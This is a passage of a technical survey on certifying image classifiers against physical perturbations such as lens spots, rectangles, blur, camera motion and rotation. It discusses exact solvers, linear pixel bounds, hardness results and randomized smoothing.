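Replacing the product with a new variable does not work here, because both opacities also appear on their own and so fix the product's value. A free variable would admit images that no pair of spots can produce. This result depends on the rule for overlaps. If the program uses only the more opaque spot at each pixel, as the SLAM Adversarial Lab does, the combined opacity is $\max(a_1,a_2)=a_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2-a_1)$. For two spots of the same fixed colour, the image is then piecewise linear in both opacities, and an exact analysis is possible again.

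The simplest way to include position and radius is to list their whole-pixel values and analyse one opacity line for each combination. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 possible centres, so radii from 1 to 40 pixels give about two million lines. At one second per line, a single computer would need 23 days for one image. A 32 by 32 pixel image with radii from 1 to 6 pixels needs 6,144 lines, which would take less than two hours. The lines are independent, so many computers can share the work.

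This enumeration does not prove robustness for centres between pixels. The nearest whole-pixel centre is at most 0.71 pixels away, so for a soft black spot with radius 40 pixels and opacity 0.5, moving the spot there changes any pixel by at most 0.008, or about two grey levels. With a radius of 5 pixels, the limit is 0.061, or about 15 grey levels. To extend the certificate to all positions, the evaluator has to bound how much these changes can affect the margin. A counterexample on any of the lines is valid without such a bound. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running line checks first and using slower complete tools only if the checks find no counterexample.

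### Rectangles between the pixels

*OccRob* handles continuous positions exactly, but for a rectangle with sharp edges instead of a soft spot. It encodes the rectangle as extra ReLU layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the rectangle's position and size as inputs, and the image is built into its weights. Marabou, an existing solver for ReLU networks, can then check the combined network.

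The extra layers first calculate how much of each row the rectangle covers. If its top edge is at $t$ and its height is $h$, the covered share of row $i$ is

$$u_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(i+1-t-h)\big).$$

The same formula, applied to the left edge and the width, gives the covered share $v_j$ of column $j$. The next layer computes $s_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i+v_j-1)$, and the last layer mixes the rectangle's colour into each pixel in that proportion. In *OccRob*'s example, a black square one pixel wide lies over the right-hand column of a 2-by-2 image, halfway between the two rows. It covers half of each pixel in that column, so their values fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and from 0.72 to 0.36.

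The exact covered area of a pixel is the product $u_iv_j$, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly. *OccRob*'s formula gives the same value wherever the rectangle fully covers the pixel's row or column, so it differs only at the rectangle's corners, by at most a quarter of a pixel. The difference matters most for the smallest patches. A one-pixel square offset from the pixel grid by half a pixel in both directions should cover a quarter of each of four pixels, but the formula gives zero for all four, so the square vanishes. A certificate from *OccRob* applies to rectangles drawn by its formula.

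To keep the problem manageable, *OccRob* divides the range of positions into small blocks and checks each block separately, which made proofs up to 8 times faster and finding counterexamples up to 24 times faster. It also checks the rival classes one at a time, starting with the one that scores highest on the clean image, and stops at the first counterexample.

The tests used fully connected networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for seven classes of German traffic signs (GTSRB). For rectangles of a single fixed colour, the table gives the percentage of queries that reached the 60-second time limit, alongside the percentage for a direct encoding, which passes the equations for the rectangle and the network to a general-purpose solver.

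| Images | ReLU units in the classifier | *OccRob* | Direct encoding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 70 | 0.75 | 8.89 |
| Digits | 600 | 1.39 | 76.26 |
| Digits | 1,100 | 2.59 | 98.24 |
| Traffic signs | 70 | 0.06 | 33.43 |
| Traffic signs | 343 | 2.59 | 72.53 |
| Traffic signs | 1,300 | 7.03 | 96.57 |

*OccRob* averaged three to five minutes per image on the largest digit network, depending on the size of the rectangle. These classifiers are small; the largest has about a fiftieth as many units as the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur took seconds to analyse along a line.

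In a harder version of the test, each pixel under the rectangle can change independently. For the largest digit network, with a rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels and changes of up to 0.5, *OccRob* lists 17 of 30 digits as having a counterexample and the other 13 as robust. However, 23 per cent of the queries timed out, so some of the 13 should count as unresolved unless every timeout fell on an image for which another query found a counterexample.

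*OccRob*'s method does not extend directly to a spot whose opacity and position both vary. The opacity would multiply the covered share $s_{ij}$, which depends on the position, and a product of two varying quantities is not piecewise linear. A differently shaped spot avoids the product. Suppose the opacity falls from its maximum $a$ at a fixed rate $g$ per pixel of distance, with the distance measured along rows and columns:

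$$\alpha_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a-g\,|i-i_c|-g\,|j-j_c|\big).$$

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU terms, so this pyramid-shaped spot is jointly piecewise linear in its opacity and both coordinates. An exact solver can therefore handle all three as free parameters. However, fainter spots are always smaller in this model, and the pyramid would have to match photographs of real dirt as well as the original equation does.

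### Networks with binary outputs

The problem is easier for binarised networks, whose hidden units output only +1 or −1. The first layer's outputs are constant between breakpoints, so later layers cannot add new breakpoints, as they can in a ReLU network, where the first layer's outputs keep changing. Goyal and Dutta therefore obtain a polynomial-time method for a patch of one uniform colour, repeating the analysis for every whole-pixel position. A 5-by-5-pixel patch on a 28-by-28 image has 576 positions, each with at most 200 breakpoints if the first hidden layer has 200 units.

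The method can miss colours that change the classifier's output, because it tests only the breakpoints and one value below the lowest. This assumes that each breakpoint belongs to the interval above it, which is true for a unit whose input rises with the colour. But a unit whose input is $0.5-c$ outputs +1 up to and including $c=0.5$ and −1 above that. The method tests only 0.5 and 0.4, so it never tests a colour at which the unit outputs −1 and could certify an unsafe image. Also testing one colour inside each interval fixes this. The running time remains polynomial, with at most 401 tests per position in the example, or about 231,000 in all.

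The same argument works for the opacity of a lens spot, because the input to each first-layer unit is linear in $a$. It does not carry over to patches whose pixels all vary separately. Goyal and Dutta prove that this case is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle into an image, with one pixel for each true-or-false variable and a patch that covers the whole image. The number of free values therefore grows with the puzzle, so the proof does not show that checking a four-pixel patch, for example, is hard.

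### What few parameters buy

For ReLU networks, hardness also depends on how many inputs may vary. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, if the number of inputs can grow. This means that proving no counterexample exists is as hard as proving that the hardest logic puzzles have no solution. They also studied whether a ReLU layer ever gives two inputs the same output, and found an algorithm for this whose running time is about $(d+1)^d$ times a fixed polynomial, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A similar algorithm for verification would have helped with perturbations that have few parameters.

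Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions. The straightforward method extends the line analysis to $d$ parameters. Each of the $n$ units in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, and $n$ such boundaries divide the parameter range into at most about $n^d$ regions. Each further hidden layer can divide every region again in the same way. A network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, therefore has at most about

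$$n^{(\ell-1)d}$$

regions. The network is linear on each of them, so a standard optimisation method, linear programming, quickly finds the lowest margin there.

For a fixed depth and number of parameters, the bound on the number of regions is polynomial in the size of the network, but the exponent rises quickly. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound is 10,000 regions for one parameter, 100 million for two and $10^{16}$ for four. The bound also assumes that the image is piecewise linear in the parameters, which is not true of the soft spot when its position is free.

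Froese and colleagues prove that this method is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This widely used assumption states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to $d$ at a fixed depth. They leave open whether an algorithm could take about $n^{cd}$ steps with $c$ below 1.

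The proof starts from a selection problem. Given points in $k$ colours, with some pairs linked, the task is to choose one point of each colour so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. The proof encodes this problem in a ReLU network with only $k$ inputs. Each input selects the point of one colour, and the hidden units increase the output when two selected points are linked. The output reaches a certain value only if the problem has a solution. A verifier that is fast for few inputs could therefore be used to solve the selection problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

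A rectangle of fixed size and colour has only two parameters, both for position, so the method of Froese and colleagues can verify a network of any fixed depth against it in polynomial time. *OccRob* states that verification is NP-complete even for rectangles of one fixed colour, which can therefore hold only for networks of unlimited depth. The paper argues that the problem is a special case of a hard problem, but this does not prove the claim, since special cases of hard problems can be easy.

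If the network's depth is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard even with one parameter, because a single number can store many choices in its digits. The network in the proof extracts one digit per layer and then checks whether the choices solve a logic puzzle. An image classifier could do the same with the opacity of a spot, which it can recover from one pixel.

Such a network has to distinguish opacities that differ by tiny amounts, and a camera with 256 brightness levels does not record these differences. As the opacity rises from 0 to 0.5, each pixel value moves in only one direction and crosses at most 128 rounding thresholds. An image with 3,072 values therefore has at most 393,217 rounded versions. Running the classifier on all of them gives an exact answer for a network of any depth. With more physical parameters, there are soon too many rounded images to check.

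All these hardness results are about worst-case networks, which the proofs construct to encode puzzles. They rule out a method that is fast for every network, but a method may still be fast for the networks people train. Two signs of this are the 14,000 intervals on a line through a trained network and the wildfire study, in which only the questions with four parameters timed out.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights of hard networks does not, in general, make them easy to verify. Their difficulty therefore need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights that training would never produce. The proof turns a logic formula with $m$ clauses into a network with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. It needs only formulas in which either all clauses can hold at once or at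 least a tenth of them fail under every assignment. The network's highest output over all inputs is then at least $m/60$ above or below the threshold between safe and unsafe. The total effect of noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 on every weight is also proportional to $m$, but smaller, and the probability that it changes the correct verdict is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A verifier that is fast on the noisy networks would therefore also solve the original problem of telling the two kinds of formula apart.

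The number of inputs in this proof grows with the formula. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not rule out fast methods for a fixed number of inputs and does not predict running times for trained networks. Region enumeration takes about $n^4$ steps, with or without noise, for a network with one hidden layer and a perturbation with four parameters that acts linearly on the image.

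## Proving a whole range safe by bounding the pixels

When the spot's position or radius varies, each pixel's value follows a curve that a network of ReLU units cannot reproduce exactly. A proof is still possible if one straight line bounds the curve from below and another bounds it from above. The images whose pixels all lie between their lines form a relaxation, a set that contains every disturbed image but is larger and simpler than the set of disturbed images alone. If the classifier is right about every image in the relaxation, it is right under every spot in the range.

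The evaluator divides the parameter range into pieces. For each piece, a program bounds every pixel from below and above by linear functions of the parameters. A network verifier then tries to prove that the margin is positive for every image within these bounds. If the proof fails, the evaluator splits the piece and tries again on each part. The image is certified once every piece has a proof.

### One white pixel as the spot moves

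Take a soft black spot with $\beta=1$, a radius of 40 pixels and a maximum opacity of 0.5. Its centre moves along a row of the image, from directly over a white pixel to 30 pixels away. At distance $s$, the pixel's value is

$$v(s)=1-0.5\,\exp(-s^2/1600).$$

| Distance $s$ | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixel value | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.566 | 0.611 | 0.715 |

The simplest bound is an interval. The value rises with distance, so it always lies between 0.500 and 0.715.

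To find a linear lower bound, the program samples the curve at distances 0, 10, 20 and 30, then finds the line that lies on or below all four samples and is as close to them as possible on average. This line is $0.450+0.00803\,s$, which passes through the samples at 10 and 20. The method doesn't guarantee that the line stays below the curve between samples. At distance 15 the line gives 0.570, but the pixel's value is 0.566, so a proof that relied on this line would be unsound.

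The remedy is to lower the line by at least its largest error. More samples cannot establish how large that is, but a limit on the slope can. The pixel's value never falls as $s$ grows, and it rises by at most 0.0107 per pixel of distance. The error $e(s)$, meaning the line minus the curve, therefore changes by at most 0.00803 per pixel. Such a limit on how fast a function can change is a Lipschitz constant. On a stretch of width $h$ with midpoint $c$, it guarantees that

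$$e(s)\le e(c)+0.00803\,\tfrac{h}{2}.$$

For the whole range at once, this gives a limit of $0.005+0.120=0.125$, which would make the line almost useless. Cutting the range into 30 one-pixel stretches reduces the limit to 0.009. The lowered line, $0.441+0.00803\,s$, is valid at every distance.

The upper line through the samples at 0 and 30, $0.5+0.00717\,s$, lies on or above the curve, but the same check can only prove that the curve rises at most 0.002 above it. The program therefore raises the line to $0.502+0.00717\,s$. The upper and lower lines are 0.048 apart on average, while the interval is 0.215 wide.

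Practical programs keep track of the largest error found so far and split only the stretches of the range where the error could exceed it by more than a chosen tolerance. When no such stretch remains, they shift the line by the largest error found plus the tolerance, because leaving out the tolerance could make the bound unsound.

When all four parameters vary, each bound has a slope for each parameter, and the error check needs a limit on how fast a pixel can change with each one. At a radius of 40 pixels, a white pixel changes by at most 0.0107 for each pixel that the centre moves, 0.0092 for each pixel of radius and 0.01 for each hundredth of opacity. At a radius of 5 pixels, the limits for the centre and radius are eight times as large, so small spots need a finer division.

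### Why lines prove more than intervals

Suppose we add a second white pixel 30 columns from the first, so that the spot moves from one to the other, and that a tiny classifier's margin is the sum of the two pixel values minus 1.1. The spot approaches one pixel as it leaves the other. The sum is smallest, at 1.131, when the spot is halfway between them, so the margin is never below 0.031.

The intervals allow both pixels to be 0.5 at once, which would make the margin −0.1, so they give no certificate. With the lines, the first pixel is at least $0.441+0.00803\,s$ and the second at least $0.441+0.00803\,(30-s)$. When the verifier adds these bounds, $s$ cancels out and the sum is at least 1.123. The margin is then at least 0.023, which proves the whole range safe in one step.

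Intervals also succeed if the evaluator splits the range. The evaluator halves it, then keeps halving any piece where the proof fails. This certifies the whole range after 11 checks, with six pieces at the end. Splitting takes little computation for one parameter, but dividing each of four parameters into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces.

### Inside the network verifier

In a real classifier, the bounds have to pass through many ReLU units. If a unit's input stays positive or stays negative throughout the piece, the unit is linear there and doesn't loosen the bounds. If its input $z$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the verifier bounds the unit's output between two lines, for example 0 and $(z+1)/2$. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the spot's parameters, so its minimum is easy to find.

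When this bound is too loose, the verifier can split the range of a unit's input at zero and treat the two cases separately, or it can split the parameter range. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) note that splitting the parameter range works particularly well when there are few parameters. Splitting the input ranges of units suits perturbations that change many pixels independently.

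Some splitting of the range may be unavoidable, however well the lines fit. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, proved that if a verifier of this kind certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of an image with a spot on the left and one with a spot on the right shows two spots at half opacity. No single spot produces this image, but the verifier still has to prove that the classifier labels it correctly. Splitting the range into narrower pieces keeps the averages closer to images that a single spot can produce.

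### From intervals to piecewise-linear bounds

Early work on rotations passed intervals from the angle to a position in the original image, and from there to a pixel value, and the bounds became looser at each step. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced DeepG in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. DeepG bounds the whole transformation with a pair of linear functions, which it fits to sampled values and then shifts to make them valid over the whole range. In their example, a pixel of a handwritten digit changes as the digit turns by an angle $\varphi$ of up to 45 degrees. Five samples gave the lower line $1.07-0.9\varphi$, with $\varphi$ in radians. A search over the range found a largest error of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the true maximum could be no more than 0.10. Lowering the line by 0.10 gave the valid bound $0.97-0.9\varphi$.

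They gave both kinds of bound to the same verifier and split the parameter range the same way for each. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that the verifier certified.

| Images and perturbation | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digits, rotation by up to 30° either way | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Digits, shift by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 0 | 77.0 |
| Digits, small changes in shear, angle, size, contrast and brightness together | 1.0 | 72.0 |
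| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 10° either way | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation by up to 2° with 2% shear | 0 | 54.2 |

Interval bounds were acceptable for some rotations but nearly useless once two or more parameters varied. Good linear bounds needed only a few samples. For small rotations combined with scaling, linear bounds from 100 samples with a tolerance of 0.01 took 1.2 seconds to compute and certified 96.5 per cent of cases. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 increased the time to 46 seconds but raised the share certified only to 98.2 per cent.

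Semantify-NN, the system of Mohapatra and colleagues, instead writes the perturbation as extra layers in front of the classifier, which the verifier then bounds. This works well for changes of hue, which a layer of ReLU units can represent exactly. On a scale where a full turn of the colour wheel is 6, the average certified hue change for one CIFAR-10 network was 0.003 with pixel intervals, 0.35 with the extra layers and 0.97 after splitting the range. A grid search found the first failures at 1.46 on average.

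Rotation bends the pixel curves much more, and good results would have required about 40,000 pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues reduced the computation by finding the input range of each unit for every piece, merging these ranges, and constructing one set of lines for all the pieces. For a digit classifier, this raised the average certified angle from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees with ten pieces. Dividing the range into intervals of half a degree, with 100 pieces in each, raised it to 46 degrees, close to the 51 degrees at which a grid search found failures. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the certified angle was 11 degrees and the grid search found failures at 31, which leaves a wide gap unresolved. These angles also somewhat overstate robustness, because the tests considered only one randomly chosen rival class per image.

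*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps DeepG's procedure but uses two lines on each side. The lower bound is the larger of its two lines, and the upper bound is the smaller of its two. For the white pixel, the lower lines would be $0.500+0.00303\,s$ and $0.402+0.01045\,s$ before shifting. Using both instead of the single lower line narrows the average gap between the bounds by nearly a fifth.

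On a convolutional digit classifier, with one verifier call per image and a 30-minute limit, the second line raised the certified share from 20 to 48 per cent for rotations of 10 degrees. Splitting the range first made the gain much smaller. For the CIFAR-10 perturbation in the last row of the table, DeepG's certified share was 54.2 per cent. Linear bounds with a stronger verifier reached 65 per cent, and the second line added only one percentage point. The curves are nearly straight on narrow pieces of the range, so a stronger verifier helps more than a second line.

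### Blurs that need no pixel bounds

Some perturbations that look complicated are linear in their parameter. To blur an image, a program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the table of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio let the weights change at a constant rate from no blur, at strength $z=0$, to full blur, at $z=1$. For a diagonal camera shake across three pixels, the centre pixel has weight $1-\tfrac23 z$ and its two diagonal neighbours have weight $\tfrac13 z$ each. For a fixed image, every pixel is then linear in $z$, as it was in the opacity of a spot. One extra network layer can therefore represent the blur without relaxation.

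They tested a ResNet18 classifier with 11.7 million parameters on 50 CIFAR-10 images. For a uniform blur over 3 by 3 pixels, at any strength up to full, they certified 32 images and found counterexamples for the other 18. For a blur over 9 by 9 pixels, they certified 10 and found counterexamples for 40. No queries on this network timed out, and the average time per image was between about one and five minutes.

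An earlier method covers all kernels of a given size by giving each pixel an interval from the lowest to the highest value in its neighbourhood. On the same network, it certified none of the 50 images, even for 3 by 3 kernels. The narrower specification, however, does not cover shorter shakes of the camera. At $z=0.5$, the image is an equal mixture of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one, whereas a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter streak. Each length and direction of shake therefore needs its own proof.

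### Camera movement in front of a flat scene

If a camera moves while it views a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, a formula determines where each point of the surface appears in the new image. Such a mapping from one view of a plane to another is a homography. Durand and colleagues used it to extend the method of Batten and colleagues from rotations and shifts within the image to movements of the camera in space. The mapping is the matrix

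$$H=K\Big(R-\frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ and $t$ are the camera's rotation and displacement, and $n$ and $d$ are the plane's direction and distance. The program uses the inverse of $H$ to find each new pixel's source point and interpolates there.

The formula assumes that the whole scene lies on one plane and that nothing moves in front of anything else. A traffic sign is flat, but the houses behind it are farther away and shift by a different amount when the car moves. A certificate for a displacement therefore covers only images in which the sign and houses move as if painted on the same wall. If the camera only turns about its own centre, $t$ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the result holds for scenes of any shape, except at the padded edges.

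Perspective involves dividing by depth, which complicates the error check because the slope is unbounded where the depth reaches zero. In the experiments, a sideways turn brings the depth to zero only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the tested ranges. Interpolation also makes the slope jump when the source point moves from one group of four pixels to the next, so the program uses the steepest slope in any of the groups the point crosses.

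Durand and colleagues timed their program against their reimplementation of the earlier method, using rotations within the image, which both can handle. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, the average time to compute the bounds fell from 88 to 7 seconds for a digit and from 910 to 99 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. For 20 degrees, they fell from 90 to 36 seconds and from 891 to 531 seconds. The new bounds enclosed up to 7 per cent less area.

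They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each dataset, moving the camera in one way at a time. The table gives the percentage of images certified.

| Movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Roll (turning about the line of sight), up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways), up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
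| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The share of digits certified was highest for roll and sideways movement, which under the study's assumptions reduce to a plain rotation and a shear of the image, without perspective effects. As the yaw range widens from 1 degree to 10, the share falls from 76 per cent to none. Part of this fall may be due to the proof rather than the classifier, because the pixel curves bend more over a wider range and the bounds become looser. Durand and colleagues name splitting the range as the usual remedy, so this might recover some certificates at 10 degrees.

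### Why a proof fails

A verifier can fail to certify a range for several reasons. If the two-pixel classifier's threshold were 1.14 instead of 1.1, its margin would be −0.009 with the spot halfway between the pixels, so no method could prove the range safe. With a threshold of 1.125, the margin would never drop below 0.006, but the lines guarantee only that it is at least −0.002, so the proof would fail even though the classifier is safe. On a larger network, the verifier may also run out of time before it finishes.

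| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier fails somewhere in the range | The real disturbed image, drawn from the parameter values, gets a wrong answer | Record the counterexample |
| The pixel bounds are loose | The verifier's suspect image differs from the real one, which gets the right answer | Split the parameter range |
| The bounds inside the network are loose | The pixel bounds are already tight, but the margin's bound stays negative | Split units or use a stronger verifier |
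| Time ran out | The verifier stops without a proof or a suspect image | Allow more time or use smaller pieces |

A verifier that finds a violation inside the relaxation can usually supply the corresponding parameter values. The essential check is to redraw the image by applying the true perturbation at those values, then run the classifier on it. If the classifier is right, those values do not give a counterexample, though others may. Splitting the range then helps to distinguish the first two causes, because halving a piece reduces the gap around a smooth pixel curve to about a quarter.

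Published tables do not always make this distinction. Batten and colleagues list an image as "falsified" when their verifier found what they call a valid counterexample. For a small digit network and a shear, they list 40 of 50 images as falsified with linear bounds and 37 with piecewise-linear bounds, and the rest as verified. At least three images were therefore falsified with linear bounds but verified with piecewise-linear bounds. Both sets of bounds contain every sheared version of the image, so if the proofs are correct, the counterexamples for those three existed only in the looser linear relaxation.

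The traffic-sign result needs the same caution. Durand and colleagues report that 178 of the 600 queries (six movements for each of 100 images) timed out. About 30 per cent are therefore unresolved, so the lack of certificates does not mean that every image has a counterexample. The extended table in their supplement marks no timeouts for this network, so the exact count is uncertain. Even for the queries that finished, a violation might exist only in the relaxation. They take the result as further evidence that these networks are brittle, which may well be true, since the networks also did badly against small pixel changes. To settle it, an evaluator would have to render the turned signs and show that the networks misclassify them.

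Durand and colleagues also examined a small network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images by whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide between landing and going around. They trained it without special measures for robustness and tested only images that it classified correctly. They could certify 16 per cent of these images for camera displacements of up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree.

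These movements are very small. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, a sideways turn of 1 degree shifts the picture by about half a pixel. The training images included random shifts and rotations of up to 10 degrees, so it would be surprising if half a pixel changed the answer on 99 per cent of the images. Loose bounds or timeouts probably explain some of the unproved images, but the study does not separate images with counterexamples from unresolved ones. The figures show that this proof method is far from sufficient to approve the classifier, but they do not measure how often the classifier would fail in flight.

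### How large a network can be

The annual competition gives the broadest view of what verifiers can attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026, with α,β-CROWN first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to propagate linear bounds, tunes their slopes to raise the final bound, and splits the problem if that is not enough. It accepts ReLU networks, smooth units and transformers.

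The 2026 problems included a vision transformer and VGG16, a classifier for full-sized photographs with about 138 million weights. A network's presence on the list shows only that tools can attempt it, not that they can prove it safe over a useful range. The rules cap the combined time limits for each set of questions at six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per question for a set of 100. An evaluator with a few hundred test images and a week of computing time can spend longer on each one.

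For perturbations with physical parameters, the largest networks with published certificates are residual networks for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Balunović and colleagues certified 91 per cent of images for a network with 312,000 units under rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, taking about nine minutes per image. For a ResNet-18 with 558,000 units, they certified 82 per cent at 28 minutes per image, but that network classified only 40 per cent of clean images correctly. The blur study used a similar network, and its proofs were faster because the blur has one parameter and needs no pixel relaxation.

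A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. At the speed Durand and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, computing the pixel bounds for one camera angle up to 5 degrees would take about 80 minutes per image, before the verifier starts. The lens spot avoids most of this computation. Its opacity at each pixel depends on the spot's parameters but not on the picture, so a program can compute valid bounds on the opacity once. If the spot's colour is fixed, multiplying these bounds by the difference between that colour and the clean pixel, then adding the clean pixel, gives pixel bounds for any test image. The network proof then takes most of the time, and with four free parameters it may have to cover thousands of pieces of the parameter range.

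## Changing the classifier so that it can be certified

The proofs in the previous section analyse a given network layer by layer, which becomes slow for large networks. An alternative is to deploy a classifier that takes a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly perturbed copies of each image. Certifying the vote only requires running the network many times, whatever its size or type of units. The drawback is that the deployed system must also take this vote, which means running the network many times to classify each image.

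### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the base classifier on each one. The smoothed classifier returns the most common class.

Most later work builds on a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019. Suppose that, over all possible noise, the base classifier votes for one class with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image closer to the original than

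$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$, so it is 0 for $p=0.5$ and grows as the vote becomes more one-sided.

The theorem holds because moving the image by a distance $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the base classifier changes its answer at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The share of votes then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\delta/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\delta=R$.

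The program cannot test all possible noise, so it estimates $p$ from a sample. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of a stop sign are classified correctly. The true share could be lower than 0.99, so the program uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion, which gives $p\ge0.976$ with 99.9 per cent confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.976)=1.98$, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.98=0.99$. Even if all 1,000 copies had been classified correctly, the bound would be 0.993 and the radius 1.23, so certifying a larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise.

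Unlike the certificates in the previous section, this one applies to the smoothed classifier and has a small chance of being wrong. The base classifier may still fail at a tiny disturbance. At 99.9 per cent confidence, a test of 500 images produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The deployed classifier also votes over a finite number of copies, so it can miss the true majority or have to abstain near the edge of the certified radius, where that majority may be barely above one half.

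Adding noise to the pixels gives almost no guarantee against the lens spot. A soft black spot with a radius of 40 pixels and an opacity of 0.5 moves a white colour picture by a distance of about 43. The certified radius of 0.99 covers such a spot only up to an opacity of about 0.011.

### Noise in the parameters

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, added the noise to the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels. To protect against rotation, their classifier labels many copies of the image, each rotated by a random angle, and takes the majority vote. If rotating an image by $\beta$ and then by $\gamma$ gives exactly the same result as rotating it once by $\beta+\gamma$, the theorem still applies, with $\sigma$ and $R$ now in degrees. With $\sigma=30$ degrees and $p=0.976$, the vote would be safe for every rotation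 up to 59 degrees, regardless of the number of pixels.

The vote improves accuracy on rotated images even without a certificate. Fischer and colleagues took an ordinary ImageNet classifier with 76 per cent accuracy and, for each image, chose the most harmful of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees. Its accuracy fell to 56 per cent on these images, and a vote over 1,000 further random rotations restored it to 76 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the vote raised accuracy from 26 to 85 per cent. Each ImageNet vote took 5.4 seconds on a machine with two graphics cards, which is far too slow for video. Most of that time was spent rotating the copies.

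### Resolvable perturbations

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, worked out which perturbations allow this kind of certificate. They call a perturbation resolvable if applying it twice always gives the same result as applying it once with some other parameter value:

$$T(T(x,\theta_1),\theta_2)=T(x,\theta_3),$$

where $\theta_3$ depends on $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ but not on the image. For a fixed $\theta_1$, it must also change smoothly with $\theta_2$, and different values of $\theta_2$ must give different values of $\theta_3$. In the simplest case, $\theta_3=\theta_1+\theta_2$, and the perturbation is additive.

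The definition matters because the deployed classifier perturbs an image that is already perturbed. If the camera has changed the image by $\theta_1$ and the vote adds random values $\theta_2$, the network receives the clean image perturbed by the random values $\theta_3$. The vote on the clean image uses $\theta_2$ alone. Both votes therefore use the same family of images with different probabilities, so the proof only has to compare two probability distributions.

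Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the squared width of the blur. Adding a constant to every pixel is also additive. Changing brightness and contrast together is resolvable but not additive, because the contrast change also rescales the earlier brightness change. Shifts are additive if the padding reflects the image at its edge, as Li, Rimanic and colleagues' padding does, but not if the padding is black.

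### Why rotation needs an error bound

Rotation and scaling fail the definition because of interpolation. For example, shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0 by half a pixel with linear interpolation spreads the bright pixel over two pixels of 0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas a single whole-pixel shift would have kept the bright pixel at 1. Similarly, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees makes it slightly blurrier than rotating it once by 30 degrees.

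Fischer and colleagues bounded the distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the total angle. They then made the vote of each randomly rotated image insensitive to differences of that size by deciding it with an inner vote over noisy copies. On ImageNet, they used 50 rotations with 2,000 noisy copies each, so each image took 100,000 runs of the network and 86 seconds. The largest distance they found on training images was 0.91, and they set the bound at 1.20.

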